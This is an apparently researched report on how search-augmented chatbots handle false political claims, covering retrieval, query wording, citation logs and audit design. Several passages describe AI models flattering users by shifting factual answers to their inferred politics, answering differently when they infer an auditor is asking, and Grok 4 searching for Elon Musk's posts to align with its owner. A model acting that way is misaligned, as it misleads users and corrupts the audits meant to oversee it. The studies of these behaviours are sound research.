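When a search returns a page that makes a false claim, the model may have learned the correct information in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether a model's answer follows the supplied text or its training, using 450 trivia questions on subjects such as who directed a film. Each question came with one confidently worded sentence that gave a wrong answer.

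The test presented that sentence to the model in different ways. In the simplest version, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, then received the sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. In a test with 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge.

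| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence shown alone | After the model had answered | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

With no document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often didn't know the correct answer to begin with. But this doesn't explain the whole result. In another version of the test, a single prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude on 93%. The reminder had much less effect on these two models than an actual earlier turn in the conversation.

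DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its resistance, because in about a quarter of those cases it gave neither answer. Such responses would often count as hedges in an audit of false claims.

Models switched to false answers less often when the subject was well known. After committing to an answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same. Only Gemini's rate differed little between obscure and famous subjects.

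A chatbot with web search usually reads the results before it answers, which is similar to the condition in the first column of the table. If every page it finds about a new rumour presents the rumour as true, the chatbot will probably repeat it. This may be what happened with the invented story about Moldova's parliamentary speaker. If a user brings up a dubious page after the chatbot has answered, the chatbot should be less likely to accept it.

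The difference between famous and obscure facts could also produce a partisan asymmetry. Given equally persuasive false pages about both rumours, a model might still reject the well-documented Dominion claim but accept the Starlink one. Because the documents are balanced, this counts as model bias under the definition used here. But the cause is uneven knowledge rather than a preference for one party, so retraining the model to sound more neutral wouldn't fix it.

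These rates probably overstate how easily a chatbot would accept a political falsehood. A claim that satellites changed vote counts is implausible on its face, unlike a wrong name for a film's director, and developers train their models to be careful about elections. Telling a chatbot to trust its own knowledge would give some protection against false documents, but it could also lead the model to reject true reports of events after its training ended. An auditor comparing models needs to keep this instruction the same for all of them, since it changed GPT-5.5's answers by over 90 points.

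Real search results often conflict. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) studied this for questions of opinion, using 107 controversial issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon site and published arguments for each side. Models answered neutrally worded questions with either no arguments, arguments for one side only, a 3-to-1 mix, or equal numbers of arguments for each side.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Given only documents arguing for removal, it favoured removal 100% of the time, and given only documents arguing against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. When the documents were mixed 3 to 1, it took the majority's side 93% of the time if the majority favoured removal, but only 59% of the time if the majority opposed it.

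A single dissenting document can outweigh the others. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act every time it read only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour cut its rate of opposition to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument moved their answers by more than 50 points. If models respond the same way to documents about false claims, the ratio of debunkings to rumour pages in the search results would poorly predict a chatbot's answer, and one good debunking could matter more than several pages supporting the claim.

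The models' overall persuadability is harder to judge. Triedman and Shmatikov call them open-minded on most issues, yet the five models tested on every issue scored between 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score counts only changes that reverse a model's most common answer. Arguments for the side a model already favours can rarely do that, so even an easily persuaded model would score far below 100. The models also leaned strongly to one side on many issues to begin with, giving the same answer at least 95% of the time on 39% of model–issue combinations.

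Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose a side when it had no documents, including in 83% of its answers on gun control. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Comparing Opus 4's answers with and without documents therefore has the same problem that Gemma's refusals caused in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

### Limiting which websites a chatbot can use

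He and colleagues chose which websites a chatbot could search instead of choosing its documents. They built two fact-checking chatbots using GPT-5.1 and the Exa search engine. One could search left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other could search right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In two experiments, 705 US adults used these chatbots to check political headlines, half of which were false.

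| Correct verdicts, range over the two experiments | Left-leaning chatbot | Right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 90% to 91% | 85% to 91% |
| True headlines | 88% to 91% | 80% to 86% |

The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate, mainly on true headlines. But He and colleagues gave the two chatbots different personas as well as different websites, instructing one to reflect a left-leaning ideology and the other a right-leaning one, and each to convey its ideology's principles. In the hydroxychloroquine example, such an instruction reversed the verdict even though the sources stayed the same. The gap in accuracy could therefore come from the websites, the personas or both.

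He and colleagues ran the left persona with left-leaning sites and the right persona with right-leaning sites. Separating the effect of the persona from the effect of the sites would also require running each persona with the other's sites, which would give the same four-cell design as the earlier comparison of two models on two indexes. Running a chatbot with no persona on each list of sites would show how much the sources matter in ordinary use.

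Another instruction probably made the sources look less important than they are. Both chatbots had to include one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check, where possible. The false headlines came from sites of this kind, so a chatbot otherwise limited to Breitbart and Fox News could still find a published verdict, which may have narrowed the gap between the chatbots.

The headlines could support a small test of partisan asymmetry, because a separate group of 356 people had rated how good each one would be for Democrats or Republicans if true. The final set has 33 false headlines favouring each party. By the earlier calculation, a test this size can reliably detect only a change of about 22 points between the two chatbots. Having hundreds of participants does little to make the test more sensitive, because the chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same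 headline.

Participants followed the chatbots' verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about the same amount when a chatbot wrongly called it false. The chatbot's politics had little effect on how much trust changed. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, so a larger share of conservatives than liberals used the less accurate chatbot.

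### How closely the documents resemble real search results

The main weakness of all these experiments except the last is that live search may return quite different material from what the researchers supplied. Dai and colleagues supplied two short passages, Wang and colleagues one article, and Jeripity Venkata a single sentence. The chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments could make several queries and receive up to 25 results for each. Real results also include duplicates, pages that mention a rumour without judging it, and old articles about a different claim.

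Small choices in how the documents are built can greatly change the result. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies of models that read a passage contradicting their training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. The models differed too, but Jeripity Venkata attributes the contrast mainly to the passages, because a swapped name leaves other details that don't fit it. An auditor who used one method to make false pages about left-coded claims and the other for right-coded claims could accidentally create a large asymmetry.

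The number of documents also affects how often models fall back on memorised answers. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models given 50 to 100 passages did so less than 4% of the time. Hagström and colleagues (2025) found that results from artificial conflicts did not transfer reliably to documents from real retrieval.

Auditors could narrow the gap by saving the pages that a live search returns for each rumour, then swapping only the outlets' names or removing only the debunkings. This is straightforward if the auditor can record the system's search results. For most commercial chatbots, an outsider would have to reconstruct the results from the links in the answer, which don't include every page the search returned.

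## How the model and the user's wording shape what is retrieved

Experiments with supplied documents leave out how the model affects which sources are found. The model usually decides whether to search and what to search for, and it may add what it knows about the user to the query, so a slant in the model can cause a slant in the sources. As the mediation example showed, an auditor who looks only at the retrieved pages can mistake this for retrieval bias.

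To check the false, right-coded claim that many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, one model might search for "noncitizen voting 2020 state audit results" and another for "illegal immigrants charged with voting 2020". The first query should bring up reviews of the voter rolls, which give totals, and the second should bring up local reports of individual prosecutions. Each report may be accurate, but ten in a row make the claim look plausible, and none shows how rare such cases are. Neither query names a party, and even a search engine that ranked pages perfectly by relevance would give the first model a debunking and the second a list of anecdotes.

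The model can also choose the language of the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English. The models may have translated the questions before searching, or the indexes may have favoured English pages, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

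### How far a partisan query moves the results

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how much the politics of a query changes the results when the collection stays the same. They tested five embedding models (BGE-large, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Llama-Nemotron-8B, Octen-Embedding-8B and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large) and BM25, which matches keywords. All six searched about 17,000 AllSides news articles, selected so that each story had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

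GPT-5-mini wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same article. In a pair about a proposed $10.10 minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about whether the increase is a fair way to reduce inequality and poverty, and the right-leaning one is about whether it distributes job losses unfairly.

The lean of a list of ten results is

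lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

which runs from −1 to +1. Subtracting the left-leaning query's score from the right-leaning query's score shows how far the results follow the query.

They followed it with every retriever. The average shift was 0.023 for Qwen and Octen, 0.025 for Nemotron, 0.027 for BGE, 0.043 for BM25 and 0.045 for OpenAI's embedder. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so a shift of 0.045 equals one such replacement in every four or five pairs of queries, and a shift of 0.023 equals one in about nine.

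The shift was larger for real questions. Tang and colleagues took 2,552 posts from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives, keeping only posts for which two language models agreed on the writer's politics. Among articles that two model judges both rated relevant, the difference in lean between conservatives' and liberals' results ranged from 0.069 for Qwen to 0.195 for BM25. But only 40% of the result lists contained any relevant articles, and those lists typically contained two, so a single article could change a score substantially. Across all ten results, the differences were about 0.06 or less, and BM25's was close to zero. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects, which could explain some of the difference for the Reddit posts but not for the paired queries.

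The shift in the paired queries remained after Tang and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each query's words were associated with one side, so loaded vocabulary doesn't seem to explain it. An auditor therefore can't count on deleting a few partisan words from a prompt to remove the effect. For the Reddit questions, however, the same adjustment left no clear difference for BGE or Qwen.

Search results that follow the user's politics don't necessarily create a partisan asymmetry. Suppose believers in the Starlink rumour get more left-leaning pages, believers in the Dominion rumour get more right-leaning ones, and both sets of pages are slightly and equally worse at debunking. Both correction rates would fall, but the difference between them would stay the same. An asymmetry would arise only if the effect were larger on one side, for example because that side's outlets were less willing to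 debunk their own side's rumours. Tang and colleagues measured the articles' political leaning but not whether they debunked anything.

Their queries also went straight to the retriever, whereas a chatbot's model can reword a loaded question before searching. Such rewording may have affected the results of the Persian audit.

### Searching with passages that the model wrote

In some systems, the model contributes far more to the search than a few keywords. HerO, a fact-checking system built from open models, has a language model write imaginary fact-check passages about a claim, then looks for real text that resembles them. It turns the retrieved text into questions and answers, which a model uses to reach a verdict.

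Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, deliberately slanted the imaginary passages and examined how this affected the verdict. They had Llama 3.1 8B write supporting, refuting and balanced passages for each of 500 claims, then ran each set separately through the same remaining steps of the system.

The slant of the searches affected which documents were retrieved. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two lists as the number of documents they share, divided by the number of different documents across both. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each perspective, which is a little high. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.42 means that 41% of the documents in each list are absent from the other.

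The slant of the passages had little effect on the verdicts. With HerO's ordinary passages, the system judged 334 claims refuted and 142 supported. Supporting passages raised the share of claims judged supported by 4 percentage points, a net change of 20 claims, and lowered the share judged refuted by the same amount. Refuting and balanced passages changed no category's share by more than 0.8 points. The verdicts still depended on the documents, since Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 235 claims when it judged them without any, compared with 12 in the full system.

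Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals, so more verdicts may have changed than the totals show. With refuting passages, the system's overall score fell from 0.518 to 0.49 even though the totals barely moved. The collection probably helped too, because it came with the claims and included text from fact-checking sites, so even a badly slanted search could find good evidence. On the open web, a slanted query about a new rumour might find no debunking.

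Llama also refused some requests, mostly those for supporting passages. It refused at least one such request for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused requests for refuting passages for only 2 claims. HerO's ordinary prompt produced refusals for 5 claims, so the problem mostly affects systems that ask a model to argue for one side. The system requests several passages for each claim, and Llama refused only about 5% of the individual requests for supporting ones. A developer who requested one passage for and one against each claim to make a search fair would therefore get only the passage against for roughly one claim in 19.

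For a false claim, that imbalance pushes the search towards debunkings. It could make checks of true claims that sound like conspiracy theories less reliable. Even with a neutral search index, it could also produce a partisan asymmetry if the model refused to support one side's false claims more often than the other's. Bakke and Heggelund did not sort the claims by politics, so their results don't show whether this happens.

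### What the model infers about the user

A query can also depend on what the model infers about the user. Earlier messages may make the user's politics obvious, or ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions may carry them into a new conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) studied these two features with two partisan personas and a neutral one.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how far ChatGPT-4o and Grok adapt to a user's politics during a conversation. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulated 15 kinds of user by combining five political positions with three tones. These users argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. Later in each session, the researchers asked the chatbot the same six factual questions.

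One question was whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in about 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative users, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. Grok did so in about 65% of its answers to the most conservative users and 75% of its answers to liberals. Many of the answers without an explicit "no" mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. An auditor who counted those as corrections would find a smaller gap between user groups.

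The other open questions produced little variation. Both chatbots almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, and nearly all their answers attributed global warming to human activity. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question left more room for hedging. They also asked the chatbots for numerical confidence ratings. ChatGPT's confidence that the 2020 election was secure differed measurably even between mainstream and extreme conservatives, although GPT-4o often confused the two groups when classifying their opening messages.

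These results come closer to measuring correction than most evidence on political bias does. They can't show whether chatbots correct one side's false claims more often than the other's, because none of the six questions tests a clearly left-coded false claim. They do show that how often chatbots correct a right-coded claim can depend on the user.

The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different types of user. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of outlets that AllSides rates "Right" to the two conservative types, and 81% of its recommendations of outlets rated "Left" to the two liberal types. Recommending an outlet isn't the same as retrieving its pages, but if a model makes the same assumptions about users when it writes search queries, two people who ask about the same rumour will get different evidence.

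The abstract of *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that the chatbots converged towards the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do.

Models may adapt their answers to auditors, as they may to other users. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, changing only what the prompt said about the person asking. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. For the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, the researchers recorded whether each model's answers were closer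 to those of Democrats or Republicans. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| What the prompt said about the person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' | Model expected the person to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% to 77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% | 19% |

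The ranges cover the six models, and the last column gives averages. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model accommodates an asker it assumes is left-leaning. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than 5 points, as expected if they had already assumed something similar.

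The conservative label moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure. Much of that difference probably arises because models that already give mostly Democratic answers have little room to move left. At the midpoints of the ranges, the progressive label roughly triples the odds of a Democratic-leaning answer and the conservative label cuts them to about a seventh, so the effect is still uneven when measured in odds, but much less so.

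The questionnaires cover opinions, and a model could adapt its view of immigration policy more readily than its account of a vote count. But the answer about illegal immigrants voting suggests that factual answers can shift too. In an audit of false claims, the prompt often reveals the user's politics. Someone who asks why the media is hiding Starlink's role in the 2024 election sounds like an opponent of Trump. An auditor who words every rumour as its believers would therefore changes the user's apparent politics along with the claim, and giving the model a balanced set of documents doesn't fix this.

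A better design would have an apparent liberal, an apparent conservative and a user with no visible politics ask about every rumour. Logging the model's search queries would show whether it adapts its searches to the user's apparent politics or only the wording of its answers.

### Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users could see a model's assumptions shape its search queries. Grok 4, then xAI's new model, displayed its searches, and on contested questions it sometimes searched for posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner. The software developer Simon Willison described searches containing "from:elonmusk", which limits results on X to Musk's posts. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported on July 11 that the model often referred to Musk's opinions on sensitive subjects, although its official instructions didn't tell it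 to.

xAI explained the behaviour in a public statement. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. The displayed searches confirm what the model looked for. The reason is xAI's own account.

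By July 13, xAI had added a note to the system prompt saying that Grok shouldn't automatically base its preferences on its developers' public statements, and that xAI was working on a fix to the underlying model. The company then changed the prompt again, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Willison reproduces the new line, which requires Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

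According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, the statement also said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI told the model to distrust outside sources and avoid searching when asked about its own identity.

The two faults began at different points in the search. Grok searched for Musk's posts, and any search engine that understood the query would have returned them. The search for the surname question was reasonable but returned bad material. From the retrieved pages alone, both faults would look like problems with the sources, so the queries are needed to tell them apart. The coverage doesn't establish how often Grok searched for Musk's views, and the reported cases concerned opinions, so they provide little evidence of how reliably it corrected false claims.

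### Replaying the queries

Auditors can separate query writing from ranking by saving a model's queries and using them again elsewhere. Let A(m, w, i) be the partisan asymmetry when model m answers from the pages that index i returned for queries written by model w. Three comparisons then isolate three steps:

- A(m, P, X) − A(m, Q, X) is the effect of having P write the queries instead of Q.
- A(m, P, X) − A(m, P, Y) is the effect of using index X, with its ranking rules, instead of index Y.
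- A(P, w, X) − A(Q, w, X) is the effect of having P read the pages instead of Q.

Two readers, two query writers and two indexes make eight combinations, so an audit with 500 false claims per side would need 8,000 answers. The effects of the query writer and the index can also be measured without generating any answers, by counting how many of the top ten results debunk each claim. That count would show whether the queries are worth investigating further.

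A simpler version sends queries written by the researcher, such as "Starlink 2024 election vote count", to several search indexes. The model is not involved in the search, so any partisan difference in the results comes from the indexes or from poorly matched queries. However, real models may write quite different queries.

When a model decides not to search, there is no query to replay. Dropping those claims would hide one of the model's most important decisions, so the auditor can record an empty set of pages for them, then repeat the test with search forced on. Some queries work only on one system. For example, "from:elonmusk" has a special meaning on X, but other systems may treat it as ordinary text. If a provider's search system rewrites a query after the model sends it, the saved query isn't the one that produced the results.

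No published political audit appears to have replayed one chatbot's queries through another model or search system. Two of the studies above did something similar to parts of this design. Bakke and Heggelund changed the text used for the search but kept the collection and the final model the same. Tang and colleagues sent identical queries to six retrievers over one collection, and the size of the partisan shift varied about twofold between them. Neither study used queries from a commercial chatbot or compared corrections of left-coded and right-coded claims.

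## Evidence from logged queries and citations

An auditor needs a record of a chatbot's queries to replay them, but companies disclose only some of what happens during a search. A complete log would include the queries the model issued, the pages the search system returned, the pages the model opened and the pages it cited. For the Starlink rumour, a model might issue two queries, get back 20 pages, open four and cite two.

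| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What outsiders can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Queries issued | Whether the model searched, and in what words | Available through many developer interfaces and visible in some apps |
| Pages returned | What the index and its ranking rules offered for those queries | A list of addresses, which the company may have shortened |
| Pages opened | Which pages the model read beyond the search extracts | Available from some interfaces only |
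| Pages cited | Which sources the user can check | Visible in the answer |

At the end of 2025, the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned the model's queries and some page addresses. Anthropic's interface encrypted the text of the results, so auditors could see which pages came back but couldn't read the extracts the model had read. Moonshot's interface returned no page addresses in the Persian audit. Most consumer apps show little beyond the links, so auditors who want fuller records usually have to study the developer interface, where the search settings may differ from the app's.

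A list of opened pages is also an incomplete record of what the model read. Search results usually come with short extracts, and a model can reach a verdict from those without opening a page.

### Pages retrieved but not cited

Search Arena, a website run by the evaluation company LMArena, lets people ask two search-augmented models the same question and vote for the better answer. Researchers took 13,929 of these answers, from March and April 2025, and counted the different pages in each answer's search log that the answer didn't cite. They treated every logged page as visited, so the count doesn't distinguish pages the model opened from pages the search only returned.

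Gemini gave no citation in 92% of its answers, and its log contained no pages for 34%. For a typical question about current affairs, the study's regression predicts about three uncited pages per answer for both Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar models, but only 0.18 for GPT-4o.

The researchers think GPT-4o's figure, which suggests nearly perfect citation, mostly reflects what OpenAI disclosed. The log seemed to include little except the pages the answer cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its log, and in limited tests ChatGPT's ordinary interface listed far more visited sites. If the researchers are right, an auditor who compared the log with the citations would have found no preference for citing one side's pages, even if the model had one, because the two lists were nearly the same.

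Settings also change how many pages a chatbot cites. When a model retrieved one more page than its opponent on the same question, it added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the version. Perplexity's versions alone covered almost that whole range. Two chatbots could therefore retrieve equally balanced pages and still show users quite different lists of citations.

Uncited pages distort a measure of political lean only if they lean differently from the cited ones. The researchers did not sort the pages by politics, but some evidence suggests that chatbots leave out certain kinds of source more than others. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026) describes a researcher's work in progress on ChatGPT's queries and retrieved addresses, using prompts about political leaders in the US, the UK and Europe. It gives no figures, but it reports that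 ChatGPT repeatedly accessed Wikipedia, rarely cited it, and usually classed it as untrustworthy when asked to rate its sources. If the pattern is common, citation lists omit a source that may supply much of the background for political answers.

### Which news outlets the chatbots cited

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed a larger set of Search Arena answers, from March to May 2025. The set contains 366,087 citations from 12 models, and 9% of the citations link to news sites. The two studies aren't independent, because they draw on the same platform at about the same time.

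| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Some of these may not be citations in the ordinary sense. Yang's totals average 4.7 links per answer for Google's models, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 92% of Gemini's answers cite nothing. For Perplexity, they average 9.3 per answer, close to the median of 10 pages in its search logs. The researchers who counted uncited pages rebuilt the citation record from the raw data because they thought the platform's version did not properly separate citations from search logs. Yang may have used a record that mixes the two. In that case, the columns for Google and Perplexity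 mostly describe what the search returned, while OpenAI's column describes what the model cited.

Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. The next four outlets after Reuters were the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, all of which had content agreements with OpenAI. The concentration may therefore be partly due to licensing, which determines what the search can supply, as well as to any preference in the model. Yang measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. The index was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google.

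Models from the same company cited very similar outlets. Their similarity scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. Either a shared search system or similar training would produce this pattern, and the data can't distinguish between them.

Yang describes the political lean as pronounced. Most citations went to outlets in the centre category, and the lean comes from the near absence of right-leaning ones. Low-quality outlets were also rare. DeVerna and colleagues found the same combination of left-leaning audiences and high reliability when GPT models checked PolitiFact claims. In Yang's data, users' votes were not significantly linked to the leaning or quality of the news sources, so such votes would put little pressure on companies to change those sources.

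Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. Yang's results therefore show which outlets these chatbots cite in general use, and the list might be different for questions about political rumours.

### How researchers score a source's leaning

Yang's leaning scores come from DomainDemo, the Twitter dataset that DeVerna and colleagues also used. It matches more than 1.5 million accounts to US voter registration records and covers about 129,000 websites. Robertson and colleagues built an earlier score of the same kind in 2018 from about half a million accounts. Both run from −1 (Democrats only) to +1 (Republicans only), and Robertson and colleagues' score is 0 when equal proportions of the two parties shared a site. A formula with these properties is

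score = (r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the share of Republicans in the sample who posted a link to the site and d is the share of Democrats who did. If 2% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans shared a site, its score is (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −0.33. That is Yang's cut-off for a left-leaning outlet, so on this formula an outlet counts as left-leaning once Democrats are at least twice as likely as Republicans to share it.

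The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian all count as centre outlets in Yang's data, although He and colleagues used the Guardian as a source for their left-leaning chatbot. Those classed as left-leaning include Le Monde, El País, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina. The scores are based on the politics of the Americans who shared each outlet on Twitter, and a Democrat's link to a Russian business site is weak evidence of that site's politics.

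Foreign outlets may explain much of the left lean in news citations. For questions in English, the left-leaning share of news citations was about 10 percentage points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for comparable users in the US. A study of how chatbots correct US political claims should therefore score US outlets separately.

Even an accurate score for a site's audience does not measure the slant of a single page. Wire reports, opinion columns, sports results and fact-checks from the same site all receive the same score. People also share articles to attack them. If a chatbot cites a Fox News report that debunks the Dominion rumour, the citation counts as right-leaning under an audience score, although the page contradicts a right-coded claim.

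Organisations such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check instead have people rate outlets on their content, which avoids the problem of foreign audiences but depends on the raters' judgement. These ratings still apply to whole outlets. Scoring individual pages would suit an audit of corrections better, and the most useful label would be whether a page says the rumour is true, says it is false, or leaves the question open.

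### Choosing a baseline

A score of zero on an audience scale is a convenient midpoint, but it isn't necessarily what an unbiased search would produce. With all four records, an auditor could trace the lean of the citations back through each step:

cited − available = (returned − available) + (opened − returned) + (cited − opened)

Each term is the average leaning score of a set of pages, and "available" means all the relevant pages on the web. Suppose the averages are −0.10 for the available pages, −0.20 for those returned, −0.22 for those opened and −0.30 for those cited. The queries, index and ranking then together contribute −0.10, the model's choice of pages to open contributes −0.02, and its choice of pages to cite contributes −0.08. But no log contains all the available pages, so an auditor has to estimate their average or replace it with another baseline.

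Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) used Google News as the baseline in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to US tariffs. They searched Google News for the same topics and scored the outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

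The chatbots drew on fewer outlets than Google News, which returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. Politically, the outlets returned by GPT-4o mini and Claude were somewhat to the right of those in Google News, and Gemini's were slightly to the left.

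These results are compatible with Yang's. Audits of Google's search and news results have often found a left lean, so a chatbot can be left of zero but right of Google News. A few missing outlets could produce much of the difference. All three chatbots returned the New York Times and the Guardian less often than Google News did, and the Times was suing OpenAI at the time. Losing two large outlets that many raters place left of centre would move a chatbot's average to the right even if the model had no political preference. The missing outlets can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini returned fewer links to both and still ended up slightly to the left.

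Minici and colleagues repeated the test with 16 user descriptions that combined age, sex, wealth and left or right politics. None significantly changed the results. This suggests that a user's stated identity has less effect on which news a chatbot finds than on which outlets it recommends in conversation, at least when the user simply asks for the latest headlines.

Such findings also become outdated quickly. In 2025, Claude returned more links to government sites, including the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, than the other two chatbots. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study of the 2026 Senate races, Claude almost never cited government pages. The questions also differed, so the change may not be due to the model or its search system alone.

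#### Which pages are available

Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, including those run by AI companies, which pages not to collect, though compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most-visited websites used robots.txt to block GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI.

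Whether left-leaning or right-leaning sites block GPTBot more often depends on how leaning is measured. Among about 15,200 sites with Robertson and colleagues' audience scores, 18.5% of sites between −0.5 and +0.5 blocked it, compared with 7.3% of those further left and 7.0% of those further right. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Both results can be correct, because many outlets that raters place on the left have audiences mixed enough to fall in the middle band.

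If search systems respected the same restrictions, blocking would shift results to the right. If a pool with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets lost 19.6% of the first group and 4.1% of the second, the left-leaning share would fall from 50% to about 46%. Blocking on this pattern can't explain a left-leaning citation list, because some other factor would have to outweigh its effect to produce one.

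These figures probably overstate the effect on search. In every category of political leaning and factual quality, fewer outlets blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' requests, than blocked GPTBot. Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Washington Post, also let in OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, so the available pages differ between AI companies. Blocking may have more influence on what models learn in training, which would affect how much of an asymmetry comes from the model rather than from retrieval.

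#### Leaning and reliability

Suppose a search for a rumour finds 50 pages from sites with left-leaning audiences and 50 from sites with right-leaning audiences, and raters consider 40 of the first group and 20 of the second reliable. A system that chose only pages rated reliable, regardless of politics, would draw two-thirds of its results from sites with left-leaning audiences. The lean in this example comes from the correlation between audience leaning and reliability ratings.

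Real search systems seem to filter for reliability. Among rated news outlets, 55.4% of those with high factual standards blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. If outlets blocked search crawlers at similar rates and nothing else filtered the results, those with low standards would be overrepresented. Yet Yang found that they were rare, which suggests that ranking, licences or the model's own choices favour better-rated sites.

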